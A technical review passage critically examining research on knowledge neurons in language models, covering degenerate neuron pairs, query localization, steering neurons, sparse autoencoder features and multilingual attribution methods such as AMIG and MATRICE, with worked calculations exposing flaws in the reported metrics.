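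The team found degenerate pairs in multilingual BERT and in mGPT, a multilingual model in the style of GPT. The pairs were distributed across layers similarly to knowledge neurons in general, which are mainly in the final layers of multilingual BERT and in the early, middle and final layers of mGPT. We can conclude little from this resemblance, since the pairs are drawn from those same knowledge neurons. The team also found pairs in BERT and GPT-2, so the pairs can't simply consist of one neuron for each of two languages. The team reports the results as the percentage of neurons in each layer, which doesn't show how many facts have a degenerate pair.

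### The fact-checking test

The team tested whether the pairs could be used to tell true statements from false ones. They made false statements by replacing the answer with another from the same relation, such as Dar es Salaam instead of Dodoma for the capital of Tanzania. They split each relation's queries into two parts. They collected the degenerate neurons that recurred often enough in the first part, and classified a statement from the second part as true if those neurons had a high enough average activation. For comparison, they had each model classify the statements directly.

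Precision is the share of accepted statements that are true, and recall is the share of true statements that the test accepts. F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$. Each cell below gives precision, recall and F1 in that order.

| Model and language | Model's own judgement | Degenerate neurons | Reported gain in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual BERT, English | 0.222, 0.986, 0.362 | 0.493, 0.599, 0.541 | 49% |
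| Multilingual BERT, Chinese | 0.010, 1.000, 0.020 | 0.870, 0.524, 0.654 | 3,170% |
| mGPT, English | 0.010, 1.000, 0.021 | 0.311, 0.709, 0.433 | 1,962% |
| mGPT, Chinese | 0.0002, 1.000, 0.0004 | 0.966, 0.511, 0.669 | 167,150% |
| BERT, English | 0.301, 0.983, 0.460 | 0.504, 0.571, 0.535 | 16% |
| GPT-2, English | 0.010, 1.000, 0.021 | 0.315, 0.608, 0.415 | 1,876% |

The gain of 167,150% comes from dividing by a number close to zero:

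$$\frac{0.669 - 0.0004}{0.0004} = 1{,}671.5$$

Rounding alone makes this percentage gain meaningless. Baselines of 0.00035 and 0.00045 both round to 0.0004 but would give gains of about 191,000% and 149,000%. The absolute F1 of 0.669, the best of the six, is more informative.

The baseline is hard to believe. A recall of 1.000 with a precision of 0.0002 means that mGPT accepted every true statement and about 5,000 false ones for each of them, although the team describes making one false statement from a true one. If half of the statements were true, accepting all of them would give a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.667. That F1 is higher than five of the six results for degenerate neurons and practically equal to the sixth. Some of those results can't come from a balanced test either, since the English figures for mGPT imply at least 1.6 false statements for every true one.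 We would need the actual ratio of true to false statements to judge any of the results.

The test also lacked a comparison with ordinary knowledge neurons. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024) made that comparison on a different dataset in *Cracking Factual Knowledge*. In GPT-2, F1 was 0.508 with degenerate neurons and 0.500 with all knowledge neurons, and in LLaMA 2 7B it was 0.502 and 0.468. The gap was wider when they located the neurons using the true answer to the statement under test (0.667 against 0.618 in GPT-2), but someone who already has the true answer can check the statement without neurons. Knowledge neurons may well respond differently to true and false answers, but the tests give little reason to think that degeneracy is the cause.

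### Two neurons that only add up

A more basic problem is that two neurons can meet the conditions for a degenerate pair without holding the same information. Suppose the model's log-odds for "Dublin" are 5, and two neurons each contribute 3. The probability at log-odds $m$ is $1/(1+e^{-m})$.

| Suppressed | Log-odds | Probability of "Dublin" | Fall in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither neuron | 5 | 0.99 | – |
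| One neuron | 2 | 0.88 | 0.11 |
| Both neurons | −1 | 0.27 | 0.72 |

This pair counts as degenerate with cut-offs of 0.15 and 0.5, even though neither neuron takes over from the other. Each contributes 3 whether or not the other is active, and the first loss looks small only because the probability hardly changes when it is close to 1.

Paraphrasing the query could also change whether the pair passes, even if its neurons contribute the same amount. If another query gives log-odds of 3 and the neurons still contribute 3 each, suppressing one lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.50, and the search drops both because each matters too much alone. If the log-odds are 8, suppressing both only lowers the probability to 0.88, so the pair fails the second condition.

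Measuring the losses in log-odds would separate the two cases. Here the joint loss is 6, which equals the sum of the separate losses. If the neurons were true substitutes, the separate losses would be near zero and the joint loss would be much larger than their sum. Even that pattern would not show that a fact is stored twice, because two neurons that both make "Dublin" more likely in any context could replace each other without storing any information about Ireland.

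### Larger groups based on connection weights

*Cracking Factual Knowledge* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2025), the conference version of the 2024 preprint, points out two limits of the pair search: a fact may need more than two neurons, and the search ignores how neurons are connected. In the paper's new definition, a fact has several components, each a set of neurons. Any one component should be enough to produce the answer, and suppressing all of them should make the answer unlikely.

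The method groups a query's knowledge neurons by distance. For neurons in neighbouring layers, the distance is $1/|w|$, where $w$ is the weight of their connection. For neurons in layers further apart, it is the length of the shortest path through other knowledge neurons, and for neurons in the same layer it is infinite. The method then raises a distance threshold from zero, joins neurons whose distance is within the threshold, and records how long each cluster lasts before it merges with another.

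Suppose neurons a and b have a connection weight of 2, so their distance is 0.5. The cluster {a, b} lasts from 0.5 until neuron c joins at a distance of 1, and {a, b, c} lasts from there until d joins at 5. Chen and colleagues keep clusters that last more than half as long as the longest-lasting one, which here leaves {a, b, c}. A cluster becomes a component if the answer has a probability of at least 0.3 when it is active.

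Chen and colleagues don't define the connection weight, which needs explaining because feed-forward neurons in neighbouring layers of a transformer have no direct link. The output of one layer passes through other operations before reaching the next. A natural choice for the weight would be the product of one neuron's value vector and the other's key. The distance also ignores the sign of the weight, as they acknowledge, so a neuron that inhibits another counts as just as close as one that excites it.

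They tested the method on GPT-2 and LLaMA 2 7B with TempLAMA, a dataset of facts with dates. The 2024 preprint lists how far the answer's probability fell, relative to its original value, when they suppressed some or all of the components in GPT-2:

| How the groups were formed | Some components suppressed | All components suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| New method | 9.3% | 55.6% |
| K-means, a general clustering method | 34.4% | 38.9% |
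| The 2023 pair search | −0.8% | 0.9% |

The new groups behave much as the definition requires, but the 2023 pairs don't, because suppressing everything in them hardly changed the answer. The result in LLaMA 2 was similar, with a fall of only 2.0%. This is surprising, because the pairs should have been listed on the grounds that suppressing them together had a large effect, and it casts doubt on the earlier findings about them.

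The conference version makes this failure harder to see because it replaces the two percentages with a single score. For two components, the score is the difference between the percentages, so the 2023 pairs in GPT-2 score 1.68. For three or more, it is the final jump divided by the standard deviation of the earlier drops. The published averages, such as 26.82 for the new method in GPT-2, mix these two kinds of score. Dividing by the standard deviation also raises the score of groups whose partial drops are nearly equal, even if the final jump is modest.

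Simple addition is a less convincing explanation for the larger groups. If six components each contributed 1 to log-odds of 5, suppressing five would lower the probability by 50%, and suppressing all six would lower it by 73%. In their charts for the new method, Chen and colleagues report a fall of less than 20% as long as one component remains, and of about 40% to 60% once all are suppressed. This suggests that some components can compensate for others.

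Problems with the measurements weaken this evidence. Part of the pattern is due to selection, because the method keeps only components that support the answer well. The preprint's full results also include average falls in probability of more than 100%, which the stated formula cannot produce, so the calculation must differ in some way from the description.

### Damaged and paraphrased queries

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the groups help a model cope with damaged queries. They replaced, inserted or deleted a token, then measured how much the answer's probability fell compared with the intact query. The drop was small in the unmodified models, but suppressing the degenerate neurons increased it to roughly 30% to 50%. Suppressing other knowledge neurons had less effect.

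Additive effects on the log-odds could also produce this result. Suppose damage to the query lowers the log-odds by 1. Starting from 5, that reduces the probability by about 1% in relative terms. If suppressing two neurons has already reduced the log-odds to −1, the same damage reduces the probability by 56%. The larger drop could occur simply because the model was already less confident, even if the suppressed neurons have no special role in handling errors.

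Paraphrases enter the study through a different experiment. Chen and colleagues trained the models on altered facts written as prose, while allowing only certain neurons to change. They then asked for the new facts in queries and in paraphrases of those queries. The results for GPT-2 were:

| Neurons free to change | Accuracy on queries | Accuracy on paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Degenerate neurons | 58% | 51% |
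| Other knowledge neurons | 55% | 32% |
| All neurons | 63% | 56% |

The model learned the new facts about equally well whichever kind of knowledge neuron was trained, but it was much more accurate on paraphrases when the degenerate ones were trained. In LLaMA 2 the gap on paraphrases was smaller, with 60% accuracy for degenerate neurons and 52% for the others. This fits the idea that degenerate neurons are used for several wordings of a fact. However, the training changed the neurons of many facts at once, so the accuracies don't show whether different wordings of one fact used different neurons in its group.

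### Could each wording use a different member?

If neurons could stand in for one another, a model could give a stable answer while its active neurons changed. "The capital of Ireland is ___" might activate neuron a and "Ireland has its capital in ___" neuron b, with each able to replace the other. The two coarse sets would have little overlap, as they do for many facts, but the fact would still depend on one group of neurons. This would fall between the localization assumption and query localization, because the fact would determine the group and the wording would determine which member is active.

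To test this, researchers would need to suppress a alone, b alone, and both together under each wording. The table shows the loss in log-odds expected under each of three explanations, if the neurons together contribute 6.

| Explanation | First wording: a, b, both | Second wording: a, b, both |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutes: either neuron is enough | 0, 0, 6 | 0, 0, 6 |
| Separate neurons for each wording | 6, 0, 6 | 0, 6, 6 |
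| Addition: each neuron contributes half | 3, 3, 6 | 3, 3, 6 |

Suppressing both neurons produces a loss of 6 in every case, so only the losses from suppressing each neuron separately can distinguish the explanations. The experiment should also record each neuron's activation. If b compensates for a in the first wording, suppressing a should make b more active or increase its effect on the answer.

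A transformer computes its layers in sequence, so a later neuron can respond when an earlier one is suppressed, but not the reverse. If a comes before b and is inactive in the second wording, it can't become active to compensate when b is suppressed, and the loss would be 6 instead of 0. Substitution between neurons that aren't already active may therefore work in only one direction.

The erasure experiments in *Knowledge Localization* fit this hypothesis only partly. For inconsistent facts in LLaMA 3, erasing a query's neurons usually didn't stop the model from answering it, so other neurons could have taken over. But when erasure did make the model fail on the query, it still answered most of the paraphrases correctly, and the neurons it used for them evidently didn't compensate for the erased ones on the original query.

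The existing groups are also a poor starting point for the experiment. Both methods search only among the knowledge neurons of a single query, so every member must have a high attribution score for that wording. They would miss a neuron that is inactive for that wording but takes over in another. The search would have to start from the union of the neurons found for several wordings, then test the groups on wordings not used to find them.

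Neither *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* nor Chen and colleagues' later work tests which members of a group each wording uses. TempLAMA would make a first test easy, because it repeats some facts for up to eleven different years. Comparing the groups for "Tom Brady plays for ___" across those years would show whether they stay the same when little more than the date changes.

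## Why rewording changes the attributed neurons

Some of the change in attributed neurons between paraphrases may come from noise around the attribution cut-off, and some from neurons that can replace one another. Attention may also select different neurons for each wording, the neurons may steer the output without storing facts, the model may know the fact in only some wordings, or the fact may lie along a direction that involves many neurons. More than one of these explanations could be true, and some predict nearly the same results.

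### Attention and query localization

Under query localization, the neurons attributed to an inconsistent fact depend on how the query is worded. By itself, this mostly restates the low overlap between the neurons found for different wordings. Chen and colleagues explain the low overlap by claiming that each wording leads the attention modules to activate one set of neurons and leave the sets for other wordings inactive.

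To test this, they changed the attention weights and measured the effect on the neurons. For each query, an attention head computes a table of weights, in which each row is a position that receives information and each column is a position that supplies it. Every row adds up to 1. Chen and colleagues selected the columns with high totals, which they call knowledge synapses. If $A^{(r,c)}_{(l,h)}$ is the weight in row $r$ and column $c$ for head $h$ of layer $l$, they select a column when

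$$\sum_{r} A^{(r,c)}_{(l,h)} > \tau, \qquad \tau = \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{C L H}\sum_{l,h,r,c} A^{(r,c)}_{(l,h)}$$

Here $L$, $H$ and $C$ are the numbers of layers, heads and columns, and the scaling factor $\alpha$ is 0.3.

They then suppressed or amplified the weights in these columns in GPT-2, LLaMA 2 7B and LLaMA 3 8B. This clearly changed the average activation of the query's own neurons and the probability of the answer. It barely changed the activation of random neurons or of neurons found for the fact's paraphrases.

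Rewording would change the query's own neurons somewhat under any explanation, because attention feeds the feed-forward layer. In *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Yu and Ananiadou traced which layers activate the 100 most important feed-forward neurons for a sentence in GPT2-large and Llama-7B, and found that attention layers in the middle-to-late part of the model played a large role. This finding doesn't show that rewording changes which neurons are used, since it would also hold if every wording used the same ones.

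The informative part of Chen and colleagues' result is therefore its selectivity, but that also calls for caution. The cut-off is loose. Every row adds up to 1 and the table has as many rows as columns, so the average column total is always 1 and $\tau$ is always 0.3. If a head spreads its attention evenly over all the tokens so far in a nine-token query, seven of the nine columns pass. The formula also doesn't involve the answer, so the selected columns may be unrelated to the fact. The intervention may simply disturb much of the model's attention.

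The comparison neurons are also weak controls. Attribution tends to select neurons that are active for the query, whereas random neurons and those found for other wordings will often be inactive for it. A better control would be neurons that are equally active for the query but have low attribution scores.

The result for consistent facts is also puzzling, because these facts share more neurons between wordings. Changing the attention weights should therefore noticeably affect some of the neurons attributed to their paraphrases. Chen and colleagues report no significant change in those neurons and make no exception for consistent facts. The shared neurons may be too few to change the average much.

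Amplifying the columns affected the answer much less than suppressing them. Chen and colleagues conclude that attention was already selecting the right neurons, so amplifying it could add little. But if most columns pass the cut-off, amplifying them together hardly changes their proportions, so the effect could be small even if attention wasn't selecting neurons.

A more direct test would be to copy attention weights from one wording to another. The two queries about Christoph Ahlhaus differ only in "has" and "holds", so their attention weights should line up if each word is a single token. If query localization is right, running the "holds" query with the weights from the "has" query should bring back many of the "has" neurons. If the "holds" neurons stayed the same instead, that would suggest the attention weights don't select them.

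### Neurons that steer the output

A neuron can affect an answer without storing anything about it. In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) argues that this is true of knowledge neurons in the last feed-forward layer of GPT-2 Small (layer 11, counting from zero). He describes a circuit of 27 neurons in this layer. Seven are active on most text, and the other twenty mostly matter when the next word is hard to predict. In his view, the circuit adjusts predictions that attention has already formed.

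Balogh repeated Dai and colleagues' attribution on 20 factual prompts, restricted to this layer. On average, 7.3 of each prompt's top 20 neurons belonged to the circuit, compared with 0.18 expected by chance. (He reports a ratio of 36.5, but these figures give about 41.) His appendix acknowledges that this baseline is too lenient, because attribution selects influential neurons and the circuit's neurons are influential by definition. He puts more weight on how often the same neurons recurred. Eight of the circuit's neurons each appeared for 16 to 19 of the 20 prompts, although the answers were as different as "Paris" and "Jupiter".

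Balogh then set each prompt's top 20 neurons to zero. This raised the probability of the correct answer by 8.0 percentage points on average. The probability rose for 17 prompts, hardly changed for two and fell for one. He argues that these neurons push the output towards common function words such as "the", so removing them makes the correct answer more likely.

This result is strange for neurons chosen by Dai and colleagues' method. Suppressing any one neuron with a positive score lowers the answer's probability, so suppressing twenty of them together could raise it only if they interacted strongly. A simpler possibility is that Balogh ranked the neurons by the size of their scores and ignored the sign, though he doesn't specify this. The top 20 would then include neurons that lower the answer's probability when active, which Dai and colleagues' cut-off would exclude.

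Yu and Ananiadou found the opposite effect with a different method. They scored each neuron by how much its output raises the log probability of the correct answer, then set the top ten feed-forward neurons in the whole model to zero. The answer's average probability fell from 7.1% to 3.4% in GPT2-large and from 21.5% to 9.2% in Llama-7B. A fall was expected because they chose neurons that support the answer, but its size shows that a few feed-forward neurons can substantially affect the answer's probability.

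Balogh has other evidence that layer 11 doesn't retrieve facts. For 160 prompts, he added up the contributions of the roughly 3,040 neurons outside the circuit and checked which words the total favoured. The correct word was in the top ten for only 18 prompts, mostly where the context left few options, as in "300,000 km per ___". For the capital of France, "Paris" ranked 6,092nd, compared with fifth in the full model. But an earlier layer could store the fact and retrieve it before layer 11. Balogh accepts that middle layers promote correct answers, and he leaves open whether his argument applies to BERT.

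### High overlap between facts, low overlap within them

Balogh's recurring neurons seem hard to reconcile with Chen and colleagues' results for a GPT-2 of the same size. Two of Balogh's prompts, though about different facts, share on average at least five of their top 20 neurons, counting only the eight that recur. Chen and colleagues found little overlap even between two wordings of the same fact.

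Balogh searched only the final layer, while Chen and colleagues searched all twelve. A few neurons that recur in the final layer could be a small part of a set drawn from the whole model.

The cut-offs also differed. Balogh always took 20 neurons, however low their scores, so a neuron that has a small effect on almost every prompt would keep appearing. Chen and colleagues used a score threshold, which such a neuron may not reach.

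The consistency score can also be low when some neurons recur in every wording, as in the invented core pattern. Suppose a fact has nine wordings, and each one's set contains the same eight steering neurons plus twelve that no other wording selects. Any two wordings share eight neurons out of 20. Yet the consistency score is

$$\frac{8}{8 + 9 \times 12} = 0.07$$

which is below the 0.1 cut-off for a consistent fact. With 29 unshared neurons per wording, the score would be 0.03, the average for inconsistent facts in GPT-2. So high overlap between facts and a low consistency score within each fact can occur in the same model.

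Filtering also affects which neurons are attributed to a fact. Balogh describes one search per prompt and no filtering for neurons shared by many wordings, so his results concern coarse sets. Filtering would not necessarily remove steering neurons, since they could recur in every wording. But steering neurons that did so would also recur for unrelated facts, and in BERT-base the refined sets for facts with different relations share almost no neurons.

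Balogh's account has a weakness as an explanation of why neurons change with the wording, because the steering neurons stay the same. The turnover would have to come mainly from the other neurons in each top 20, an average of 12.7, and he doesn't report what those do. Some of the circuit's neurons respond to grammar, such as one that is active on words like "into" and "per" in prepositional phrases. If such neurons caused the turnover, queries ending in "in" should share more neurons with one another than with other wordings of the same fact.

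Balogh also predicts that edits to these weights should carry over to other phrasings. Chen and colleagues' results in GPT-2 count against this, at least for inconsistent facts, where the effect of erasing neurons rarely carried over to paraphrases. But they erased neurons throughout the model, so erasing only those in layer 11 would be a fairer test.

### Wordings the model gets wrong

A model may answer correctly when a question about a fact is worded one way but not when it is worded another way. Elazar and colleagues found this in BERT-base with ParaRel, and Shi and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 7B also stopped answering some questions correctly when the query changed.

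*Hallucination-R1* (2026) describes a system that generates paraphrases to expose such failures. The paraphrases tend to be longer than the original questions, but length alone doesn't clearly distinguish the ones that make a model fail, so filtering out long queries is unlikely to prevent the failures.

Wrong answers could change the neuron set because attribution still scores neurons for the correct one. Suppose that one neuron only raises the logit of "Dublin" (its score before the model converts scores into probabilities), while a second neuron only lowers the logit of "Cork" by the same small amount. Both make "Dublin" more likely, because the probabilities of all words must add up to 1. If $p_D$ and $p_C$ are the probabilities of "Dublin" and "Cork", the second neuron's attribution score relative to the first is approximately

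$$\frac{p_C}{1 - p_D}$$

| | Wording the model gets wrong | Wording the model gets right |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Dublin" | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| Probability of "Cork" | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| Score of the "Cork" neuron relative to the "Dublin" neuron | 0.61 | 0.10 |

If the "Dublin" neuron has the top score, the "Cork" neuron is above the usual cut-off of 0.2 in the first wording and below it in the second. The set of attributed neurons changes, even though both neurons behave the same way, because a different wrong answer competes with the correct one.

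A study of rewording should use only the paraphrases that the model answers correctly, and should also match them by the answer's probability, because a correct answer can still have a low probability. Yu and Ananiadou used a similar filter, though they didn't compare paraphrases. They kept sentences where the correct word was among the model's top ten predictions and ranked above other words of the same kind, such as other capitals. This left 1,350 sentences for GPT2-large and 3,141 for Llama-7B, but the correct word still had an average probability of only 7.1% in GPT2-large.

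Facts that a model gets right in every wording may be unusually easy, so it would be better to compare wordings within each fact than to keep only those facts. If the model correctly answers "Dublin" in six of nine wordings, researchers could compare how much the attributed neurons overlap between two wordings it gets right with how much they overlap between one it gets right and one it gets wrong. If wrong answers cause the change in neurons, the overlap should be much higher when both answers are right.

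Two results suggest that wrong answers are not the main cause of low overlap. After Chen and colleagues' single-query erasures, the models still answered most paraphrases of inconsistent facts, so they could probably answer those wordings correctly before the erasures. Inconsistent facts are also more common in LLaMA 3 8B than in GPT-2, a much weaker model. If wrong answers were the main cause, the stronger model should have fewer such facts. This comparison is imperfect because the models also differ in architecture and perhaps in the size of their neuron sets.

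### Facts spread over many neurons

Neurons may be the wrong unit for locating facts. A model can represent more things than it has neurons by using combinations of neurons, which researchers call superposition. Each fact would then correspond to a direction, a particular pattern across many neurons, and each neuron would help represent many facts.

Suppose a fact adds 1 to the input of each of ten neurons, and later layers receive the sum of their activations. Each neuron's activation equals its input, or zero if the input is negative. One wording subtracts 2 from the inputs of neurons 1 to 4, and another subtracts 2 from the inputs of neurons 7 to 10. The first wording leaves neurons 5 to 10 active, and the second leaves neurons 1 to 6 active. The sum is 6 both times, but only neurons 5 and 6 are active in both wordings.

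This would also explain the erasure results. Removing the first wording's six neurons reduces its sum to zero but leaves the second wording's at 4 out of 6, which may be enough for the correct answer. Query localization predicts much the same results, so low overlap and poor generalisation aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

Researchers mostly look for such directions with sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to express a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. *The Knowledge Microscope* compares features with neurons on ParaRel facts in two 2024 models, Gemma-2 2B and 9B. Removing a fact's features lowered the answer's probability by about 85% in relative terms, roughly 1.9 times as much as removing its knowledge neurons. Removing only the top feature lowered it by about 60%, three times as much as removing a single neuron.

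The strongest features came from the vector after the feed-forward layer. That vector also carries the output of attention and all earlier layers, so removing these features takes away more than the feed-forward neurons contribute. Features from the neurons' own activations are a fairer comparison, and their effect was only slightly weaker. Removing a feature also means replacing the activations with the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction, which can itself damage the answer.

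The closest test of rewording used 1,500 invented private facts, such as a person's social security number, with six queries each. The team trained the models on these facts and then tried to erase them:

| | Features | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Original queries wrong after erasure | about 80% | about 65% |
| Reworded queries wrong | about 70% | about 25% |
| Unrelated queries still correct | about 70% | about 20% |

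Erasing features carried over to new wordings much better than erasing neurons did. But the neuron results are odd, because after the erasure the models still answered about 75% of the reworded private queries and only 20% of the unrelated ones. Perhaps they did badly on the unrelated queries even before the erasure. Facts that a model has just learned from six fixed queries may be stored differently from those it learned in ordinary training. The test measures the effect of an edit, so it doesn't show whether two wordings activate the same features.

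Evidence from GPT-2 Small gives weaker support for autoencoders. In *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, Chaudhary and Geiger (2024) tested whether they could change the country the model assigns to a city without changing its continent, and vice versa. They copied selected parts of the model's internal vector from a prompt about one city into a prompt about another. For example, replacing the "country" part for Paris with the one for Tokyo should make the model place Paris in Japan but still in Europe.

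Chaudhary and Geiger used 40 cities and scored each method by its average accuracy on the two attributes. In the two layers they report in detail, individual dimensions of the vector scored 71% to 73%. The best of four autoencoders scored 70% to 73%, and the others scored between 39% and 64%. Directions learned by supervised training on examples of the desired answers scored 94% to 96%. They call the individual dimensions "neurons", but these are not the intermediate feed-forward units that Dai and colleagues scored.

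This supports the idea that facts lie along directions, though it also suggests that autoencoders may fail to find them. In the earlier of these layers, replacing the model's vector with an autoencoder's reconstruction was alone enough to reduce the model's knowledge of the cities by 5% with the best autoencoder, and it removed almost all of that knowledge with the worst. The supervised directions had an advantage because the training and test examples used the same 40 cities and the same kind of prompt. Neither method was tested on new wording.

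The features active on a text can change when it is paraphrased. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) measures how often rare features that are active on a text stay active on its paraphrase. In one comparison the share was below 80%, even after the training was changed to make features more stable. The autoencoders in this study keep only a fixed number of the most active features for each input, so a feature can drop out because others have become stronger. Similarly, a neuron can miss the attribution cut-off when the top score rises. The study measured rare features in general, so features that represent facts may be more or less stable.

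The list of features also depends on chance. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026) reports Paulo and Belrose's (2025) finding that autoencoders trained on identical data learn substantially different features when their random starting points differ. According to *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), the features that fail to reappear often track surface form, such as capital letters, prefixes and punctuation, while stable ones more often reflect how words function in context. A paraphrase changes surface form, so the least reproducible features may also be the most sensitive to rewording.

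Supervised directions avoid some of these problems and allow a clearer test. Researchers could learn a direction for a fact from half of its wordings, remove that direction while the model answers the other half, and compare the effect with that of removing the neurons found from the first half. If removing the direction changed the answers no more than removing the neurons did, there would be little reason to think the direction captures the fact better.

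## Methods for finding neurons shared across languages

A paraphrase usually keeps some of the original words, so a neuron that contributes to the answer in both versions may only be responding to "Ireland" or "capital". A translation into Chinese keeps none of those words, so a neuron that contributes in both languages probably doesn't depend on the wording and is more likely to be related to the fact. Research on pre-training gives some reason to expect such neurons. Riemenschneider and Frank, in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, found that three multilingual models began pre-training with separate representations for each language, which gradually converged.

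The researchers who proposed query localization also proposed two ways to find language-independent knowledge neurons. AMIG, from *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, uses one query per language and keeps the neurons that pass a threshold in every language. MATRICE, from a 2024 preprint, uses several paraphrases per language and combines the scores before applying a threshold.

### A baseline for every word

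AMIG stands for "architecture-adapted multilingual integrated gradients". It differs from Dai and colleagues' method mainly in that it raises a neuron's activation from the level it has when one word of the query is missing, rather than from zero. "The capital of Ireland is ___" has five words, so AMIG makes five incomplete versions. It replaces the missing word with a mask in BERT-style models and with an end-of-text marker in GPT-style models.

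Let $\overline{w}$ be the neuron's normal activation and $b_i$ its activation without word $i$. Since only this neuron changes, the integral is again a difference between two probabilities:

$$\mathrm{Attr}_i = P(\overline{w}) - P(b_i)$$

AMIG adds up these differences over all the words. Suppose the probability of "Dublin" is 0.60. It falls to 0.35 when the neuron is set to its activation without "Ireland", and to 0.50 when it is set to its activation without "capital". The other three words make no difference, so the neuron's total is 0.25 + 0.10 = 0.35. A neuron whose activation stays the same whichever word is missing scores zero, even if the model can't answer without that neuron. This seems a sensible way to exclude neurons that are active on almost any text.

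The published formulas leave some doubt about what the team calculated. The integral correctly multiplies the average gradient by $\overline{w} - b_i$, but the sum that approximates it multiplies by $\overline{w}$ alone. If a neuron's activation drops only from 2.0 to 1.9 when a word is removed, this would make its score twenty times too large. The MATRICE preprint has the correct multiplier, so this is probably a misprint. *Knowledge Localization* also describes the method differently, saying that markers replace all the words at once.

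The last step divides each neuron's total by the sum of the totals in its layer. If two neurons in one layer score 0.30 and 0.10 and the rest score zero, their final scores are 0.75 and 0.25. Two neurons with 0.003 and 0.001 in another layer get the same final scores, although they have a hundredth of the effect on the answer. If a layer's total is negative, the division reverses the signs. The division therefore makes neurons from different layers hard to compare, but the method then uses the threshold to compare them.

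### Intersecting the languages

For each language $k$, AMIG keeps the neurons whose scores exceed a share $\tau_k$ of that language's top score. The language-independent knowledge neurons are those that pass in every language:

$$\mathcal{N}_k = \{\,w : \mathrm{Attr}_k(w) > \tau_k \max \mathrm{Attr}_k\,\}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \bigcap_{k} \mathcal{N}_k$$

The team set a separate $\tau_k$ for each language because attribution scores differ greatly between languages. A relative threshold already partly corrects for this, and a separate factor gives the researcher another way to change the result. Lowering the factor for Chinese adds neurons to the Chinese set, which can enlarge the intersection but cannot shrink it. The paper does not report the values of these factors.

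The queries came from mLAMA, with one in English and one in Chinese for each fact, so the effect of language can't be separated from the effect of wording. The intersection also gets less reliable as languages are added. If the method correctly detects a shared neuron 80% of the time in each language, and the errors are independent, the neuron has a 64% chance of being in the intersection of two languages but only a 21% chance with seven.

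The main text shows which layers contain the neurons shared by the two languages, but doesn't report how many there are per fact or what proportion of each language's knowledge neurons they make up. In both multilingual BERT and mGPT, the shared neurons are concentrated in the last one or two layers, although mGPT's knowledge neurons for a single language also appear in the early and middle layers. The team suggests that a model can encode language-independent facts only in its final layers.

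Balogh's results suggest another explanation. He found neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small that had high attribution scores for prompts about completely different facts. Neurons like these would easily end up in the intersection of two languages' sets. To test for this, the team could have intersected the English set for Ireland with the Chinese set for France. If this gave about as many shared neurons as using Ireland both times, the neurons wouldn't be specific to the fact.

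### Editing the shared neurons

The team tested the neurons by suppressing and amplifying them. For each operation $x$, they divided the average change in the probability of the target fact's answer by the average change for a random fact of a different type, and then added the two ratios:

$$SR_x = \frac{\Delta \mathrm{Prob}_{\text{relevant},\,x}}{\Delta \mathrm{Prob}_{\text{irrelevant},\,x}}, \qquad SR = SR_{\text{enhance}} + SR_{\text{suppress}}$$

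They call this score a success rate, but it isn't a percentage of successes. It would be 2 if both operations changed unrelated facts as much as the target fact.

| Neurons edited | mBERT, English | mBERT, Chinese | mGPT, English | mGPT, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those of the language tested | 4.035 | 10.285 | 5.603 | 7.859 |
| Those shared by both languages | 2.359 | 7.175 | 2.542 | 8.868 |
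| Those of the other language | 2.139 | 2.292 | 2.400 | 2.350 |
| Both languages' neurons, in turn | 3.800 | 4.092 | 4.285 | 3.654 |

(The first row comes from a separate experiment with the same measure.)

Editing the shared neurons always worked better than editing the other language's neurons, but in English the difference is small and both scores are close to 2. If suppressing and amplifying contributed equally to the scores, editing the shared neurons in multilingual BERT changed the English fact only 1.18 times as much as an unrelated one, compared with 1.07 times for the Chinese neurons. This is very weak evidence that the shared neurons are specific to the fact.

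The Chinese results look much better, and in mGPT the shared neurons outperform the full Chinese set that contains them. But the ratio can be high because an edit barely affects the unrelated fact, even if it barely affects the target too. An edit that lowers the target's probability by 30% and an unrelated fact's by 5% has a ratio of 6, while one that lowers them by 3% and 0.4% has a ratio of 7.5. I would want to see the two changes separately before concluding that the shared neurons matter more in Chinese than in English.

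The team also argues that editing each language in turn doesn't guarantee better results, because in Chinese it scored 43% lower in multilingual BERT and 59% lower in mGPT than editing the shared neurons. In English, it scored 61% and 69% higher, respectively. Part of this advantage may be artificial, because if the team amplified the two languages' neurons one after the other, any neuron in both sets would have been doubled twice, making it four times as active.

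None of these tests includes random neurons. The team did compare AMIG with Dai and colleagues' method within a single language. On English, AMIG scored 2% higher in multilingual BERT and 8% higher in mGPT; on Chinese, it scored 84% and 44% higher.

### Adding paraphrases and five more languages

Cao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *One Mind, Many Tongues*, criticise AMIG for relying on one query per language and for covering only English and Chinese. They built RML-LAMA, a dataset of 7,849 facts from eight relations in Chinese, English, Finnish, French, Hungarian, Japanese and Korean. It has more than 170,000 queries, with an average of about four per fact in English and 2.6 to 3.4 in the other languages.

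They gave Claude 3 Opus the English paraphrases and the existing mLAMA template and had it write the non-English paraphrases. When samples were poor, they explained what was wrong and had it try again, but they report no accuracy check by native speakers. Their example of the process raises doubts, because the "French" template for a person's birthplace, "[X] syntyi [Y]", is Finnish. *Qualifying Knowledge and Knowledge Sharing in Multilingual Models* has since introduced a similar resource, Multi-ParaRel, in a study of ten languages.

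Cao and colleagues' method, MATRICE, scores each neuron for every query much as AMIG does, including the division by the layer's total. It then combines the scores for a fact's $T$ wordings in one language:

$$s = \alpha_1\,\mathrm{mean}(\mathrm{Attr}_1, \dots, \mathrm{Attr}_T) - \alpha_2\,\mathrm{sd}(\mathrm{Attr}_1, \dots, \mathrm{Attr}_T)$$

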